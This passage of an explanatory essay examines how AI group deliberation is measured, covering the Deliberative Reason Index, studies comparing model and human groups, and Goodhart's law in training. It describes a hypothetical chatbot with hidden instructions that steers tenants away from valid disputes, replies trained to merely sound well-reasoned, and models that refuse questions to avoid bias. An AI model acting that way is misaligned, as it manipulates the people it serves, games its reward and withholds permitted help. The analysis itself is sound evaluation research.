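The differences add up to 0.9, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 0.9 = 0.4. Ben and Chidi lower it most, because they see the issue fairly similarly but want different rules. Two people can disagree without lowering the index. A tenant and a landlord with a correlation of −0.7 on both measures would have a difference of zero, because their opposed preferences fit their opposed reasons.

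Flechtner gives the DRI's range as −1 to 1, but the formula's lower bound is −3. If two people rate every consideration alike and rank the policies in opposite orders, their difference is 2 and their DRI is 1 − 2 × 2 = −3. Only a group of two can score this low, because the pairs in a larger group can't all differ by 2. The mistake has little practical effect, since most real groups score between 0 and 1.

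The index has some validation of its own. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 19 forums and found that it rose in 16. In a Swedish study, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that took the survey twice without deliberating, which is good evidence that deliberation caused the rise.

The largest change they describe came from a citizens' jury on a road through Queensland's Daintree rainforest, where the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. The jurors had shared many concerns from the start, but misleading claims from environmental and development campaigns had divided them over what to do. All 19 forums were in Western countries, so the index may work differently elsewhere.

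### What Flechtner found

| Measure | Model groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality (AQuA) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.3 to +0.4 | −1.2 |

Diversity here is the average distance between two participants' survey answers. The DRI gain for models is the difference between runs with the longer instructions and runs with no discussion.

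The models' gain in DRI was less than a third of the human gain, and the models started with about a third of the diversity. People's views also moved closer together during discussion, while the models' views moved slightly apart. An evaluator with only the AQuA scores would miss these differences and conclude that the models deliberated about as well as people. The models' DRI rose most, by about 0.24, on a concrete question about replacing a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell when they discussed Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala.

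These comparisons are rough. The human AQuA scores come from Europolis, not from the 12 assemblies, so people and models were discussing different topics. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which introduced the benchmark, calls the models' DRI gain small but reliable, but its 95 percent interval (−0.004 to 0.076) includes zero and overlaps with the human interval (0.026 to 0.196). The models also had only two rounds of discussion. Human forums usually have facilitators and balanced information, and Niemeyer and colleagues found that group-building activities at the start had the largest effect on the DRI.

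The design partly explains the low diversity. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner set the randomness of their output to zero, so similar answers were likely. But even groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about 9.5, roughly half the human level.

Flechtner also ran a pilot with agents that had different viewpoints. He sorted the answers of real assembly members into five clusters for each topic, had a model describe each cluster's outlook, and gave each agent one description. In 60 discussions on three topics, starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level. The DRI changed by −0.058, which could easily be chance. The agents came to agree more about considerations (+0.066) but not about policies (−0.008). People discussing the same topics had converged on both, more on policies (+0.104) than on considerations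 (+0.077).

Flechtner concludes that the models tend to adjust their values to fit their policy preferences. The results don't establish this, because they show only which answers moved. The instructions may explain part of the pattern, since they required each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in the survey and the discussion. An agent that changed its policy ranking would arguably have disobeyed. But this doesn't explain why the ratings of considerations moved anyway. Some clusters also contained only one person, whose unusual outlook then got one of the five seats. This helps explain why diversity exceeded the human level.

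As further evidence, Flechtner cites a 2025 study in which Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave the survey to 54 models and compared their answers with those of 526 people in 24 cases. The models' average DRI was 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the people. People scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases, but they consistently outperformed only 23 of the 54 models, and the rest were about level with them. The people had already deliberated, while the models had not seen any of the discussions, so the gap is weak evidence of how models would respond to one.

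### Newer models and stricter controls

The models in Flechtner's study date from late 2025. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In each group, six agents, three on each side, discussed a Korean policy question for three rounds. Two other models scored the discussions on parts of the Discourse Quality Index and on whether the agents responded to each other.

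Jang and colleagues then checked whether these scores could distinguish groups that clearly differed. For example, they compared ordinary GPT-6-sol groups with groups in which no agent changed sides.

| Group | Agents who changed sides | Justification (0–3) | Common good (0–2) | Respect (0–2) | Response to others (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 1.94 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| No agent changed sides | 0% | 1.98 | 1.24 | 1.95 | 0.96 |

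The groups that never changed position scored at least as well as the others on everything except appeals to the common good. People can listen carefully and have good reasons not to change their minds, so this alone doesn't discredit the scores. Jang and colleagues' other comparison is more damaging. They reran the groups so that no agent could see what the others had written. These monologues scored at least as high as the discussions on justification, common good and respect, so high scores on those three measures are not evidence that a discussion took place. In five of the six models, the agents also ended up on much the same sides whether or not they could see each other's writing.

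Jang and colleagues then compared simulated discussions with a real one. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens spent three days discussing whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Support among those who took a side was 59.3 percent just before the session and 59.2 percent after it. The researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records and had them discuss the same question. With every model, a majority ended up opposed, and support ranged from 31 to 49 percent. The real session included experts and moderators, so some of the difference may come from the simulation's simpler format.

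It is easier to tell whether agreement means anything when the question has a right answer. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human groups' attempts at a logic puzzle, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. In the comparisons that best matched human and agent participation, the agents' rate of full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points higher than the human rate. The agents' consensus did not track whether the group was right. The human rate ranged from 24 to 57 percent, depending on how Shao defined participation and a final answer, so reports of consensus rates should include these definitions.

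Scores for discussion quality seem to carry some information about people. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined 6,232 statements from 116 human groups. When participants expressed support for a position, their group's opinion tended to shift towards it, especially when the statements were better justified. Perhaps people who justify their claims well are usually engaging with the issue, while models write good justifications even when no one else is there. An evaluator who borrows a measure designed for people therefore has to validate it again on models.

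### What a translation loses

A critic could say that better measurement would not solve the real problem, because turning Rawls's or Habermas's theory into a check loses the theory. This objection combines three losses, and an evaluator can do more about some than others.

Reasons are the easiest to recover. Both philosophers cared about why people accept a rule, but most scores record only the verdict. The DRI partly accounts for reasons by comparing considerations with preferences, but it doesn't measure whether the reasons are good. Five landlords who all think tenants are careless and rank "tenants pay for everything" first could get a perfect score of 1. An evaluator can guard against this by recording the landlords' arguments beside the score so others can challenge them.

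The tenants still have not taken part, and better scoring cannot change that. Henselmans and colleagues note that Habermas wanted actual argument with the people affected. An evaluator who does not involve the tenants should not claim that the score represents their agreement.

The remaining problem is that a score can measure one part of a theory without the rest. Niemeyer and colleagues compare the DRI with public reason, which concerns the content of political principles as well as the procedure that produces them. The DRI excludes content by design. If an assembly decided to bar a religious minority from the city's cheapest flats, its DRI could rise if its members' preferences now fit their prejudices better. Rawls's theory would rule out the ban, so the evaluator still needs a separate test for basic rights.

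Rawls could also revise the original position if it led to a principle he was confident was wrong. A check is harder to revise once a company has written its pass mark into a contract, so the people who adopt a check should decide beforehand who may change it and on what grounds.

### When meeting more conditions makes things worse

A chatbot that meets four of Habermas's conditions instead of three isn't necessarily closer to the ideal. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained why in their 1956 theory of the second best. When one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy. A common example is a monopoly that pollutes a river. Breaking it up would increase competition, which is normally good, but could also lower prices, raise output and put more waste in the river.

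The letting agency's chatbot could have the same problem. Suppose 100 tenants ask it about deductions they could successfully dispute. The table gives hypothetical figures for how many give up their money.

| | Chatbot gives few reasons | Chatbot gives detailed reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to discourage disputes | 20 | 45 |
| No hidden instructions | 10 | 2 |

Tenants do best when the chatbot gives detailed reasons and has no hidden instructions. But if the hidden instructions remain, better reasons more than double the harm, because they make the steering more persuasive. An evaluator who averaged the scores for reasons and coercion would record the better reasons as an improvement. Parisi and colleagues found something related in their study of facilitators, where participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced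 the outcome.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund raised a similar problem for Habermas's ideal. If one side already has power over a discussion, a disruptive protest by the other side may bring the result closer to what an ideal discussion would have produced, even though the protesters would score lower on a check for respect.

Amartya Sen questioned whether an ideal helps much in choosing between real options. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argued that someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí gets no help from being told that the *Mona Lisa* is the perfect picture. Closeness to the ideal is no better as a guide, because a person who likes red wine best may prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red. Sen thought people can often agree that one arrangement is more just than another without agreeing on what perfect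 justice would be.

Under Sen's approach, the council would compare its chatbot with the other help tenants could get. Suppose 100 tenants who read little English use each option, and 30 file a valid claim in time with the chatbot, 25 with the advice service and 12 with a printed leaflet. The chatbot would then be the best of the three for these tenants, even if it failed several checks. If the advice service did better for tenants facing eviction, the council might be unable to rank the two overall, and Sen accepted that some comparisons stay unresolved.

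In 2010, the philosopher A. John Simmons defended Rawls against Sen by arguing that an improvement now can make a larger one harder to reach later. If the council closed its advice service because the chatbot did slightly better, it might lose the staff who could have told it what was wrong with the chatbot. The ideal helps the council remember that tenants need somewhere to object. Sen's comparisons also need a standard for what counts as better. He thought that people should settle this through public reasoning, which raises many of Habermas's questions about who can take part again.

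### When a check becomes a training target

A check can also lose its value after an evaluator has validated it. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that score well, so a company could use the check on challenges as a reward. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law.

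Suppose that before training, 10 of every 100 replies to a challenge contain a good reason, and 5 contain something that only sounds like one. The check passes all 15, so two-thirds of the replies that pass are good. After training, 20 contain a good reason and 60 contain something that only sounds like one. The pass rate has risen from 15 to 80 percent, but only a quarter of the replies that pass are good. Training has doubled the number of good replies, but a pass is now much weaker evidence that a reply is good.

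Training can also shift a fault into behavior that the check doesn't measure. Vladimirova and colleagues warn that efforts to reduce bias may produce fewer biased replies but more refusals, and that many audits leave refusals out. For instance, a model that stopped answering questions about disability would no longer give biased answers to them.

The disagreement among model judges about individual texts matters more in training than in comparing models, because training rewards individual replies. In preliminary experiments, Song and colleagues trained reward models, which supply the scores during training, on judgements that began with relevant knowledge. These reward models resisted overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after quality stops improving, three times longer than ones trained on ordinary judgements. Better judgements therefore seem to delay overoptimization, though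 they may not prevent it.

An evaluator can keep some checks out of training and write new damaged transcripts after each round. If the originals' score rises from 82 to 95 percent while the damaged copies' score rises from 15 to 70 percent, the check needs replacing because the gap between them has shrunk.

Flechtner's political worry is that when a measure "hardens into a gate" that systems must pass before anyone may use them, it can change what people think good deliberation is and displace the argument about its purpose. If the council buys only chatbots that answer 80 percent of challenges, its staff may stop asking whether tenants find the answers useful.

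### Whether failing a check proves anything

Defenders of checks can concede most of this and still make a more modest claim, that a check can reveal failure even if it can't certify success. Flechtner, for example, argues that a system can't claim to deliberate if it falls short on discussion quality, reasoning or diversity, but that passing all three tests would not prove that it deliberates. Henselmans and colleagues similarly describe their critical questions as a minimal filter to catch defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. Such defences are bad whatever moral theory the evaluator prefers.

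The claim holds when the condition is necessary and the evidence of failure is clear. If residents discover that the consultation software removed every message in Polish, they don't need a complete theory of deliberation to doubt the result. The claim is less convincing for the DRI, because deliberation typically raises the index but doesn't have to. The index didn't rise in 3 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, and it would be odd to conclude that the citizens there hadn't deliberated. Flechtner's low average across many groups is therefore better evidence against the models than one group's low score would be.

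A failing score can also be a false alarm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies evade a tenant's challenge. A check catches 45 of them but also flags 95 of the 950 acceptable replies. Only 45 of the 140 flagged replies, about a third, are real failures, so a company that blocked all 140 would mostly be blocking acceptable advice. The company could instead have a person read the 140 flagged replies, which is far less work than reading all 1,000. That person could also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many evasions the check misses.
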